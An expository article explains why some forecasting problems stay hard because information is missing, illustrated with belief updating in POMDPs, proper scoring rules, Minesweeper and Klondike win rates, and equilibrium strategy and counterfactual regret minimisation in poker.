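# Forecasting problems that stay hard for a very capable agent because information is missing

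## How missing information limits a forecast

A forecast assigns probabilities to outcomes that nobody has seen yet, such as rain tomorrow, the next card off a deck or a change of government within the year. Forecasters can go wrong because they reason badly from the facts they have, run out of time to work out what those facts imply, or lack the facts that decide the outcome. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, for example, numbers on opened squares count the mines next to them. A game can come down to two covered squares, one of which holds the last mine, with nothing on the board to show which. Even a perfect reasoner can do no better than give each square a 50% chance of holding the mine.

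The *hidden state* is the set of facts that affect what happens next but that the forecaster has not observed. A forecaster's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states, given what it has observed. The *best possible forecast* gives the true probabilities of the outcomes given only those observations, and no method that uses the same observations does better on average. Even that forecast has an expected error, called the *information limit*. An agent that has the observations it needs but lacks the time to work out their implications has an additional error, called the *computation limit*. Faster computers and better algorithms can reduce the computation limit, but only new observations can change the information limit.

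### Acting on a belief

The standard model of an agent that sees only part of the state of its environment is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and three rules. T gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, R gives the reward, and O gives the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

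The agent never sees the state, so it keeps a belief b and revises it after each step by Bayes' rule. If it takes action a and then observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to predict the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that made the observation likely and less to the others, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

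Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example of a corridor of four squares with a goal on the third. The other three squares look identical. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that walks into an end wall stays put. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 10% on the first square, 45% on the second and 45% on the fourth. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, it becomes 10%, 16% and 74%. The belief shifts toward the fourth square, even though the agent has seen only identical squares, because an agent that started on the first or second square would probably have reached the goal by now. Some doubt always remains, since any move may have failed.

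A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's past actions and observations that is relevant to the present state. The agent can therefore plan from its belief alone, although computing the best plan takes much more computation than updating the belief. A forecaster that only observes needs just the part of the model used for updating. To forecast an outcome, it multiplies the outcome's probability in each hidden state by the probability its belief assigns to that state, then adds the results. If the belief is correct, this sum is the best possible forecast given the forecaster's observations.

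### Scoring a forecast and splitting the loss

Measuring either limit requires a way to score forecasts. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, so a 50% forecast scores 1 bit whatever happens, and a 25% forecast for something that then happens scores 2 bits. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, written as 0 or 1, averaged over questions. Lower is better for both. They differ most in how they treat false certainty, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite log loss but a Brier score of only 1. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the Brier score to a 1950 paper and log loss to a 1952 paper. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users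 with the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses log loss.

Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating exactly the probabilities it believes. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under any strictly proper score, the average loss is lowest when the forecast in each situation equals the true distribution of the outcome given what the forecaster observed. The best possible forecast is therefore the same under every such score. Different scores can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

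For log loss the split between the two kinds of error takes two lines. Write p(y) for the probability of outcome y in the best possible forecast and q(y) for the probability in the forecast actually given. Then

expected log loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

= −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

The first sum in the second line is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Its average over everything the forecaster might have observed is the *conditional entropy*, which is the information limit in bits. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best possible forecast and the one given. It is never negative, because the logarithm is concave, and it is zero only when the two forecasts agree. Better reasoning can reduce the divergence to zero but does not change the conditional entropy, since q does not appear in that term.

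The Brier score splits the same way. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1−p) + (q−p)². The first term is the variance of the outcome and the minimum expected score. Only the second term depends on the forecaster. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every strictly proper score.

Catt (2026) acknowledges in *On the Limits of Prediction* that these identities are standard results of information theory. His contribution is to apply them separately at each forecast horizon, the time between the forecast and the outcome. At each horizon, he asks how much the best possible forecast improves on one that ignores all observations and always gives the long-run frequencies. This gain equals the mutual information between the observations and the outcome, which is the amount by which knowing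 one reduces the entropy of the other. If the gain is below a small threshold, no model, however elaborate, can improve on the long-run frequencies by more than that threshold.

Past data can become less useful and then more useful again as a forecast reaches further ahead. Often their value simply fades, for instance where small errors in measuring the present grow over time. But Catt sketches a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle in which the past is informative one to four months ahead and again eleven to thirteen months ahead, with little in between. Adding an outside indicator that tracks the series six to eight months ahead makes it possible to forecast at those three horizons, which a better model fitted to the old data would not do.

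The series is invented, and Catt's paper tests no real data. Catt also concedes that the bound is hard to apply in practice because it depends on the true distribution p, which is usually unknown outside artificial problems. The rules of a card game determine p, but for the atmosphere or the course of a person's life it has to be estimated, and the estimates get worse as the number of observed variables grows. In such fields, a high loss alone does not show whether a forecaster lacks skill or information.

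### A coin of unknown type

A small example in which p is known exactly shows the parts separately. A bag holds equal numbers of two types of coin. One type lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly, and the forecaster has to predict the next toss. The coin's type is the hidden state.

Before any toss, each type has a 50% probability, and the best possible forecast of heads is also 50%. If the first toss comes up heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first type to 90%, because heads were nine times as likely from that type as from the second. The best forecast of heads on the next toss is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A hastier forecaster treats the first result as almost proof that the coin is of the first type and forecasts 95%.

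| What the forecaster has observed | Forecast of heads | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| One head | 82% | 0.68 | 0.148 |
| One head, with too much confidence | 95% | 0.84 | 0.165 |
| The coin's type (mostly heads) | 90% | 0.47 | 0.090 |

Of the hasty forecaster's 0.84 bits, about 0.16 come from faulty reasoning, which a short calculation would correct. Another 0.21 come from not knowing the coin's type, which can be reduced only by seeing more tosses. The remaining 0.47 stay even after the forecaster has learned the type for certain, because a coin of known type still sometimes lands on its less likely side.

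More tosses help on average but not every time. The expected loss on the next toss falls from 0.68 bits after one toss to about 0.59 after two and 0.53 after three, and it approaches 0.47 with further tosses. But a head followed by a tail returns the belief to 50% and the loss to 1 bit. The forecaster has then learned that its first impression was poorly founded, but its forecast is no better than it was before the first toss.

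A single outcome is also weak evidence of who reasoned well. The next toss has an 82% chance of coming up heads, in which case the hasty forecaster beats the careful one by about 0.2 bits. If it comes up tails, the hasty forecaster does worse by about 1.8 bits. If the two repeated the exercise with fresh coins, it would take roughly a hundred such forecasts before the average gap between their scores was two standard errors from zero. Detecting even a pure reasoning error in a track record therefore takes a fair number of comparable questions.

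### What an observation is worth

A forecast with fewer bits of loss is not always more useful to someone who must act. The *value of information* is how much better an agent can do on average if it learns a fact before it acts. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which brings a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

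An agent with one action left doesn't know which of two doors hides the tiger. Opening a door at random is worth −45 on average, so its best choice is to listen and lose 1, even though it can't act on what it hears. If it knew where the tiger was, it would earn 10, so perfect information is worth 11. One free sound before it acts would raise its belief about the tiger's side from 50% to 85%, removing 0.39 bits of uncertainty. That sound is worth zero, because opening the safer-looking door at 85% confidence still loses 6.5 on average and the agent would still choose to listen. Opening becomes the better choice only above 90%. Two free sounds agree about three quarters of the time, and when they do, they raise the belief to 97%. The pair is worth about 5.7, well above the 2 the agent would normally lose by listening twice.

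If the game has no fixed end, the best plan that Kaelbling and colleagues compute is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger growl two more times on one side than on the other. When they lower the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required margin rises to five. The agent can make up for less accurate observations here by listening more, which takes more time and incurs more listening penalties.

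For pure forecasting, Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives an exact expression for how much an observation reduces the part of a forecaster's uncertainty that knowing the hidden fact would remove. This reduction equals the information the observation gives about the hidden fact, minus the information it would still give about that fact to someone who already knew the outcome. For the coin, the first toss gives 0.53 bits about the type, and would still give 0.21 bits about it to someone who already knew the result of the next toss. The difference, 0.32 bits, equals the fall in expected loss from 1.00 to 0.68.

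Two observations can also be useful together even when neither is useful alone. In another of Young's examples, a sensor reports whether two independent fair coins match. A forecaster who has only the sensor's report, or has seen only the first coin, should still give the second coin a 50% chance of heads. A forecaster with both pieces of information knows the second coin for certain.

### Which uncertainty more observation can remove

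Statisticians often distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself and is irreducible, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the forecaster's ignorance and is reducible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), which sets out this distinction, compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the Swahili question.

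Whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what the forecaster can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap when the forecaster measures one feature and separate cleanly when it measures a second. The uncertainty in the overlap looks like chance until the second feature removes it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise notes that measuring extra features can reduce uncertainty that counts as irreducible. In the coin example, the 0.47 bits are irreducible for a forecaster who can observe only how tosses land. A forecaster who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the hand, and compute its flight, might do better. Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow for this by making an exception for Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the position and motion of everything.

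An information limit always depends on which observations are permitted, even when they aren't stated. In poker, the rules forbid players from looking at an opponent's cards, so the limit is firm within the game. A weather service, however, can launch another satellite to collect more data. Whether a limit is likely to last depends on what people can measure, how much the measurements cost, and whether they are allowed to make them.

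A shortage of past cases makes it harder to sort loss between the information limit and the divergence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow the example of a weather forecaster who may be sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may say 20% on so little data that the figure itself is doubtful. The loss from having too little data belongs to the information limit if one treats the unknown frequencies as part of the hidden state, as the coin example does with the type. It belongs to the divergence if one measures against the true frequencies, as Catt does, and reducing it then takes more data as well as better reasoning. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, finds a similar ambiguity over the error of a model too simple for its task. Some definitions count this error as irreducible because no amount of data removes it within that class of models, while others count it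 as reducible because a better class would.

Young goes furthest, arguing that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on which ways of collecting data are allowed. His example has two regions. All the training data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to the second. The question concerns the second, where outcomes follow a coin like the one above, biased 90% one way or 90% the other. A million more records from the first region would leave the forecast at 50% and the loss at 1 bit. Ten tosses in the second region would cut the removable part of the loss from 0.53 bits to less than 0.01. If a small share of the records came from the second region, it would be possible to learn the coin's bias, but the number of records needed would be inversely proportional to that share.

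A forecaster may also fail to detect that it lacks an obtainable fact. A common method in machine learning is to train several networks separately and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the two-region problem, where the removable part stays fixed at 0.368 nats (the same 0.53 bits in units of the natural logarithm). Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight had learned the same hedged forecast of 50%. That forecast would also pass a calibration check, since heads come up half the time over many drawn coins, and the check would not reveal that one toss in the right place could improve it. The problem is artificial and the networks are tiny, and it is not known how often real data have this structure.

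## Minesweeper and Klondike solitaire: games that the best play still loses

In a one-player game, chance rather than an opponent determines the hidden facts, and the rules give their exact probabilities. A player who loses has played badly, lacked a fact that mattered, or started from a deal that nobody could win. Minesweeper and Klondike solitaire are simple enough that we can at least partly separate these causes.

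Each number in Minesweeper is the count of mines in the adjacent squares, including diagonals, and when it is 0 the program opens those squares as well. The player loses by opening a mine and wins by opening every other square. The first square is always safe, because the program places the mines at random only after the player has chosen it. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Minesweeper* (2020) gives the classic levels as 8×8 squares with 10 mines, 16×16 with 40, and 16×30 with 99 for experts.

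### A guess that no reasoning removes

For example, a game on a board with three rows, four columns and three mines can end in a 50% guess between the last two squares. The player has located two of the mines, marked ●, and the third is under either A or B.

```
A  B  ●  2
1  3  ●  2
0  1  1  1
```

The 2 in the top right corner touches only two covered squares, so both must be mines. The 3 must then touch one more mine, at A or B, and the 1 to its left must have its only mine there too. No other number touches either square. The only squares that touch B without touching A are the two mines, which will never show a number. Two layouts therefore fit the board. The program placed the mines at random, so the layouts are equally likely, and even perfect reasoning can do no better than a coin toss.

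In other positions a player must still guess, but counting the possible mine layouts helps. Suppose a 3×3 board has two mines, and the player has opened two opposite corners and found a 1 in each.

```
1  A  B
C  D  E
F  G  1
```

If D is a mine, it accounts for both numbers, and the other mine must be at B or F. That makes two layouts. If D is safe, one mine is at A or C and the other is at E or G, which makes four. All six layouts are equally likely. A, C, D, E and G are each a mine in two of them, and B and F are each a mine in one. Opening B or F therefore has a one in six chance of hitting a mine, and opening any other square has a one in three chance.

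The best move depends on its immediate risk and on how the number it reveals may help later. Opening A and opening D are equally risky. But D, if safe, always shows a 2, which gives the player no new information, and the best play from there wins in three of the six layouts. Opening A wins in four, because it shows a 1 or a 2 depending on the layout, and opening one more safe square then reveals where the mines are. B is a safer first move, but it also wins in only four layouts. The player survives opening B in five layouts, but in three of those it shows a 1, and every remaining square then has a one-in-three chance of being a mine.

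No first move wins more than four times out of six, so the best possible win rate from this position is two thirds. A player who could see the mines would always win. Because the best play is known, the one-third loss rate comes entirely from missing information and not from errors in reasoning.

The same method gives exact results for whole games on very small boards. On a 2×2 board with one mine, the first square opened always shows a 1, and the player then has to guess twice, so the win rate is one third whatever the player does. On a 3×3 board with one mine, a player who starts in a corner can always win.

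### How hard it is to work out what the numbers imply

Six layouts are easy to list by hand, but the number of possible layouts can grow exponentially with the size of the board. In *Minesweeper is NP-complete* (2000), Kaye studied the problem of deciding whether any layout of mines fits a given set of numbers. A player who could solve this problem quickly could test each covered square by supposing that it held a mine. If no layout fitted, the square would be safe.

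Kaye proved that this question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. The proof builds computer circuits out of Minesweeper squares. A strip of numbers with exactly two possible mine layouts acts as a wire that carries "true" or "false", and other arrangements bend, split and combine the wires. A fast method for every Minesweeper board would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most mathematicians believe is impossible.

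A real player knows that some layout of mines fits the numbers, since an actual layout produced them. In *Minesweeper May Not Be NP-Complete but Is Hard Nonetheless*, Scott, Stege and van Rooij (2011) therefore asked whether any covered square can be proved safe from the numbers. A "no" answer can be checked quickly if it comes with, for each covered square, a possible layout that puts a mine there. Problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly form the class coNP, and Scott and colleagues argued that theirs is among the hardest in it.

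Their proof had a gap, which Hendrickson and Tockman (2024) found and repaired in *Complexity of Planar Graph Orientation Consistency, Promise-Inference, and Uniqueness*. One of the proof's building blocks sometimes let the player deduce an extra safe square, so the answer could be "yes" on boards where the proof needed a "no". Hendrickson and Tockman also showed that deciding whether a player could win a given board without guessing is just as hard, even when the mines are visible. This remains true when only one square is open at the start.

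Guessing well is at least as hard. According to *Minesweeper with Limited Moves*, counting the layouts that fit a board is known to be #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. *The computational complexity of Minesweeper* (de Bondt, 2012) proves that playing for the highest chance of winning is PP-hard, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether most possible inputs to a logic circuit make its output true.

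All of this difficulty comes from limited computation. An unlimited computer would answer each of these questions at once and would still lose half the games that end with A and B. The proofs also concern the worst possible boards as board size grows. Roos, who wrote a solver that counts layouts, expects any exact method to need exponential time in general, but finds that ordinary boards are small enough to solve quickly. His program finds the safest square for the next move, which does not always give the best chance of winning, as the 3×3 example shows.

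On very large random boards, games are lost almost entirely for lack of information rather than computing time. *Phase transition for Minesweeper* (2025) considers boards of n squares in which each square holds a mine with probability p. If p is far below n^(−1/6), the mines form small, isolated groups, and a simple program almost surely wins in time proportional to the size of the board. If p is far above that threshold, every algorithm almost surely loses, however long it runs.

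The exponent comes from a forced guess that needs six mines. Four are at the corners of a 4×4 block, and two are on one diagonal of the 2×2 block at its centre. Moving the inner two mines to the other diagonal leaves every number around them unchanged, so the player has to guess between the two arrangements. The expected number of such patterns is roughly n × p⁶, which grows without limit when p is far above n^(−1/6). A player then has almost no chance of guessing right every time. However, the theorem gives no win rate for a board of ordinary size. The expert board has 480 squares, for which n^(−1/6) is about 36%. Only 21% of its squares are mines, yet the best programs still lose most of their games on it.

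### Win rates on the standard boards

Two programmers have published results from very long runs. The README for b1f6c1c4's *MineSweeperProb* compares a fast strategy with a much slower one that searches further ahead. MSCoach, a player on the site Minesweeper Online, reports results from ten million games on each board with his own solver. The two sets of results are similar enough that both programmers probably used the usual rule, which guarantees only that the first square is safe.

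| Board and mines | b1f6c1c4, fast | b1f6c1c4, deeper search | MSCoach | MSCoach's wins without a guess, as a share of all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, 10 | 81.64% | 81.77% | 81.82% | 36.0% |
| 9×9, 10 | 91.68% | 91.69% | 91.72% | 54.5% |
| 16×16, 40 | 78.12% | 78.23% | 78.42% | 34.5% |
| 16×30, 99 | 39.62% | 40.05% | 41.04% | 5.1% |

Some program has reached each of these win rates, so the best possible play wins at least that often, apart from a sampling error of at most 0.03 percentage points. None of the rates is a proven maximum, even for the 8×8 board. A player who could see the mines would win every game, which is 59 percentage points above the rate reached on the expert board.

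Most of that gap probably comes from missing information, because extra computation has closed so little of it. On the expert board, b1f6c1c4's deeper search used about 70 times as much computing per game as the fast strategy and raised the win rate by 0.4 percentage points. MSCoach's program won about one percentage point more than that. Its 2021 version won 40.95% of ten million games. The later version won 9,690 more by guessing better, since both versions won 509,882 games without a guess. But the two solvers could share a weakness that neither programmer has noticed, and a levelling-off in win rates is weaker evidence than a proof.

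Changing the rules has a much larger effect. If the program also keeps mines away from the squares around the first one, b1f6c1c4's fast strategy wins 52.8% of expert games, 13 points more than under the usual rule. The player then always starts with a patch of open squares and numbers to reason from. Under the usual rule, a game that starts in a corner has about a 50% chance of opening this way, against about 15% in the middle of the board, because only three neighbouring squares must be free of mines. This may be why the fast strategy wins 39.6% of games when it starts in a corner and about 36% when it starts near the centre. The 13 points don't measure only the value of the extra information, because the rule change also moves mines to other parts of the board.

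### Klondike with the cards known and with the cards hidden

Klondike is the card game that Windows computers made famous as Solitaire. The player lays out 28 cards in seven piles of one to seven cards, with only the top card of each pile face up, and keeps the other 24 as a stock. To win, the player must build four separate piles, one for each suit, from ace to king. Within the original seven piles, a card can go on another of the opposite colour that is one rank higher, and only a king can fill an empty space. The player turns up each face-down card once it is uncovered. In the standard version, the player draws from the stock three cards at a time, as often as necessary.

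In *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games* (2019, final version 2026), Blake and Gent measured how often a player who knows every card from the start could win. Their program, Solvitaire, tries legal sequences of moves, keeping a record of positions it has already searched, until it finds a win, proves that none exists, or runs out of time or memory. When three cards are drawn at a time, 81.945% of deals are winnable (± 0.084 percentage points), compared with 90.480% (± 0.116) when one card is drawn at a time.

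Even a player who sees every card loses the remaining 18% of standard deals, so missing information doesn't explain those losses. Unwinnable deals are rarer in some other games, such as FreeCell, where all the cards are dealt face up and about 99.999% of deals are winnable.

Win rates are much lower when the face-down cards are hidden. *Lower Bounding Klondike Solitaire with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2009) was an early attempt to measure how well a program could play. Its best win rate on the standard version was just over 35%, according to Milas (2025) in *Playing Klondike Solitaire variants with stochastic simulations*. Milas's own program uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, drawing the hidden cards at random from those it has not yet seen, and it spends most of its time on the moves that have led to the most wins. With 50 seconds per move, it won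 44.4% of 1,000 standard games. In the variant where the player draws one card at a time, its best rate was 63.2%.

The gap between known and hidden cards is therefore about 37 points in the standard game and 27 points with single draws. Milas concludes that such programs can win more than half of all winnable standard games. But "winnable" includes deals that a player could win only by seeing the hidden cards. Suppose two black eights lie on different piles and only one red nine is available to take either of them. In one deal the ace the player needs is under the left eight, and in another it is under the right. If the wrong choice blocks the game, both deals count as winnable, yet a player who sees the same face-up cards in both can win at most one of them. Blake and Gent point out that unlimited undo removes the problem, because the player can look under one eight, go back and choose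 the other.

Nobody knows how much of the 37 points comes from choices like this, because nobody has found the best strategy for hidden cards. Its win rate lies between roughly 44%, which programs have already reached, and roughly 82%, the rate with all cards known. The difference between 82% and the best strategy's win rate is the loss from missing information, and the rest of the gap is the loss from imperfect play.

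Imperfect play accounted for part of the gap in weaker versions of Milas's program. With 5 seconds per move instead of 50, the program won only 32.2% of standard games, so at least 12 of the 50 percentage points between that and the known-card rate came from too little computation. Nothing suggests that the gains stop at 50 seconds. Milas also cites another programmer's claim to have won more than 47% of standard games, though apparently no one has checked it.

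The figures are also less precise than those for Minesweeper. Milas did not calculate confidence intervals, but the 95% interval for a 44.4% win rate over 1,000 games is about plus or minus three percentage points. A second run at 50 seconds per move, with slightly different settings, won 40.4%, and chance alone could explain the difference.

A program that plays perfectly with known cards also can't simply be used when cards are hidden. Hindsight optimisation tries to adapt one by filling in the hidden cards at random many times, estimating how each possible move would turn out if those cards were known, and choosing the move with the best average. In the example with the two eights, postponing the choice would look as if it always led to the ace, because the right eight to move is known in each imagined deal. The method therefore undervalues moves that reveal information. In Milas's tests,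 a version that used quick, rule-guided play in place of a perfect solver won 34.8% of standard games, fewer than tree search won with less computing time.

A better program could raise the lower end of the range for Klondike by winning more games. Lowering the upper end would require a proof that no strategy restricted to the visible cards can exceed some win rate below 82%. Listing a few cases was enough to prove such a limit for the 3×3 Minesweeper position, but a shuffled deck has far too many possible arrangements to list.

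## Poker: playing unbeatably without knowing the cards

The rules alone give the probabilities of the hidden facts in Minesweeper and Klondike, but not in poker, where the opponent's bets also carry information about their cards and the opponent decides how much. A large bet may come from a strong hand or from a bluff, a bet with a weak hand meant to make the other player give up. To work out which is more likely, a player needs to know how often this opponent bluffs, and the opponent has a strong incentive to bluff at a rate that is hard to exploit.

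### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version of poker in 1950 that is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and neither sees the third. The first player can check, which means betting nothing, or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second player can also check or bet. After a bet by either player, the other must either call by matching it or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if there was a bet and a call, and one chip otherwise.

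In Kuhn poker, a player with the queen can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These two situations form one *information set*, the set of all game situations that a player can't tell apart given what they have seen. The player has to follow the same rule in every situation in the set. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player.

No fixed choice of moves is stable in this game. If the second player bets only with the king, the first player should fold a queen to every bet. The second player should then bet with the jack too, to make the first player fold a queen. But if the second player bets with every jack, the first player should call with every queen, and bluffing is no longer worthwhile. A *mixed strategy*, which chooses among moves at random with set probabilities, ends this cycle. The table gives a pair of strategies that form an *equilibrium*, meaning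 that neither player can gain by changing only their own.

| Card | First player's opening move | First player, after checking and facing a bet | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Check | Fold | Bet 1/3 of the time | Fold |
| Queen | Check | Call 1/3 of the time | Check | Call 1/3 of the time |
| King | Check | Call | Bet | Call |

Each player's fractions leave the other with two choices that do equally well on average. A second player who bluffs with a jack breaks even on average against a queen, because the first player folds it two times out of three, and loses two chips to a king. The average loss is one chip, the same as from checking. When a first player with a queen faces a bet, the second player has a king three times out of four, so calling loses one chip on average, the same as folding.

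The first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. In those not shown here, the first player sometimes opens with a bet, three times as often with a king as with a jack. The second player's only equilibrium strategy is the one shown here. Every equilibrium gives the second player an average profit of 1/18 chip per hand, because acting second gives that player more information.

### What the hidden card is worth

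There are six equally likely deals. Suppose the first player keeps to the strategy above, while the second player secretly sees both cards and plays as well as possible.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Second player's average result in equilibrium | Result if the second player sees both cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | +1 | +1 |
| Jack | King | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | Jack | −2/3 | 0 |
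| Queen | King | +4/3 | +4/3 |
| King | Jack | −4/3 | −1 |
| King | Queen | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | +1/18 | +4/18 |

Seeing the other card raises the second player's profit from 1/18 to 4/18 of a chip per hand, a gain of one sixth of a chip. All of the gain comes from hands where the second player has the jack, because they can now always bluff against a queen and never against a king. With a queen or a king, the equilibrium move is already the best one, whatever the first player has.

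The figure depends on the first player not knowing about the peeking. A first player who knew would call with the queen two thirds of the time instead of one third, which would take away the profit from bluffing against it. The second player's average would then fall to 2/18, and seeing the card would be worth only 1/18.

### Hiding information by randomising

When the first player has the queen and faces a bet, the best possible forecast gives a 25% chance that the opponent has the jack. No record of earlier hands can improve on this. Suppose the opponent rolls a die whenever they have the jack, and bluffs on a 1 or a 2. The roll for this hand happens after all the recorded hands and does not depend on them. From a million old hands, the first player could confirm that the opponent bluffs with one jack in three, but could not tell whether this bet is a bluff.

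The player has to choose at random when to bluff. Bluffing with every third jack would give the right frequency, but an opponent who saw the cards after each hand could count the jacks, fold the queen when no bluff was due and call when one was.

Bluffing only partly hides the second player's card. Before the second player acts, a first player holding the queen has 1 bit of uncertainty about that card. If the second player checks, the card must be the jack. If they bet, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the average after the action is 0.54 bits. A second player who never bluffed would reveal their card every time. One who bluffed with every jack would reveal nothing, but the first player would profit by calling more often.

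The first player can limit their losses without resolving this uncertainty. Against the strategy in the first table, the second player's best average result is −1 with a jack, 0 with a queen and +7/6 with a king, which averages to 1/18 across the three cards. No opponent who sees only their own card can average more than that, however clever they are and even if they know the strategy. This limit applies to the average over many hands, and the first player can still lose two chips in a single hand. If the players take turns going first, each can guarantee at least breaking even on average.

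However, an equilibrium strategy may win less than it could against a weak opponent. If the second player never bluffed, they would still win 1/18 on average against the first player's equilibrium strategy. A first player who noticed could fold every queen to a bet and bring that average down to zero. But this would be risky, because the second player could respond by bluffing with every jack and win 3/18.

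### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Real poker has far too many information sets to solve by hand. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the method behind most strong poker programs in 2007, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It is called counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. A program plays both sides of the game against itself for many rounds and repeats these steps:

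1. In the first round, it gives every action in each information set the same probability.
2. For each action in each information set, it computes the average result of always taking that action there, with both players otherwise following their current strategies. It then subtracts the average result of the current strategy.
3. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to the information set if the player were trying to reach it. The result is the *counterfactual regret* for not having always taken that action, and the program adds it to a running total.
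4. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring actions whose total is negative. If no total is positive, it returns to equal probabilities.
5. At the end, it returns the average of the strategies from all rounds, giving more weight in each information set to rounds in which the player's own choices were more likely to lead there.

In Kuhn poker, the second player may hold a jack after the first player checks. In the first round, the first player calls half of all bets, so betting loses 0.5 chips on average and checking loses 1. The current strategy chooses each half the time, so it loses 0.75 on average, 0.25 more than betting. The second player gets the jack in a third of deals and the first player checks half the time, so the program multiplies 0.25 by one sixth and adds the result, about 0.04, to the total for betting. It subtracts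 the same amount from the total for checking. In the next round, the second player would bluff with every jack.

Later, as the first player calls more often, bluffing loses more and the regret for checking grows. The strategies can swing back and forth for a long time, but their average approaches an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the average frequency of bluffing with a jack approaches one third.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this works for any two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and neither forgets what they have seen. If both players' average regret is below a small number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the average strategies. Their upper limit on average regret is proportional to the number of information sets and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds.

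Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards and can also use five shared cards that appear in stages between rounds of betting. The two-player version with fixed bet sizes, called heads-up limit hold'em, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. They grouped similar hands together, which reduced the number to about 57 million, then ran two billion iterations of CFR in under 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 0.0022 small bets per hand from the resulting strategy, compared with 0.75 from a player who always folds. But an opponent in the full game could also exploit the differences between hands that the program treated as identical.

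In 2015, Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin largely removed that weakness with Cepheus, a program that used a faster version of CFR on the full game. Even a perfect opponent can win no more than 0.000986 big blinds per hand from it on average. The big blind, a bet one player must make before seeing any cards, is the usual unit for poker results. The game is therefore almost solved, although Cepheus plays without seeing its opponent's cards.

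### How many hands reveal an edge

Such a small weakness would be almost impossible to notice at the table, because luck dominates short matches. Suppose one player beats another by an average of 0.05 big blinds per hand, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. After n hands, the better player's expected lead is 0.05 × n big blinds, with a standard deviation of 10 × √n. The expected lead grows faster, but it takes 160,000 hands to reach two standard deviations.

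| Hands played | Expected lead (big blinds) | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Chance that the weaker player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2% |

The edge in this example is realistic. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rate, about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, as a typical profit for a strong professional. Detecting an edge half that size would take four times as many hands. Detecting Cepheus's remaining weakness would take about 100 million hands, even with a standard deviation of only 5 big blinds per hand.

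Researchers can shorten a match by removing some of the luck from the score. Suppose two players have bet everything on a pot of 100 big blinds, and one of them will win it with 80% of the possible last cards. Ordinary scoring gives that player 100 or nothing, but a luck-adjusted score gives 80 whichever card comes.

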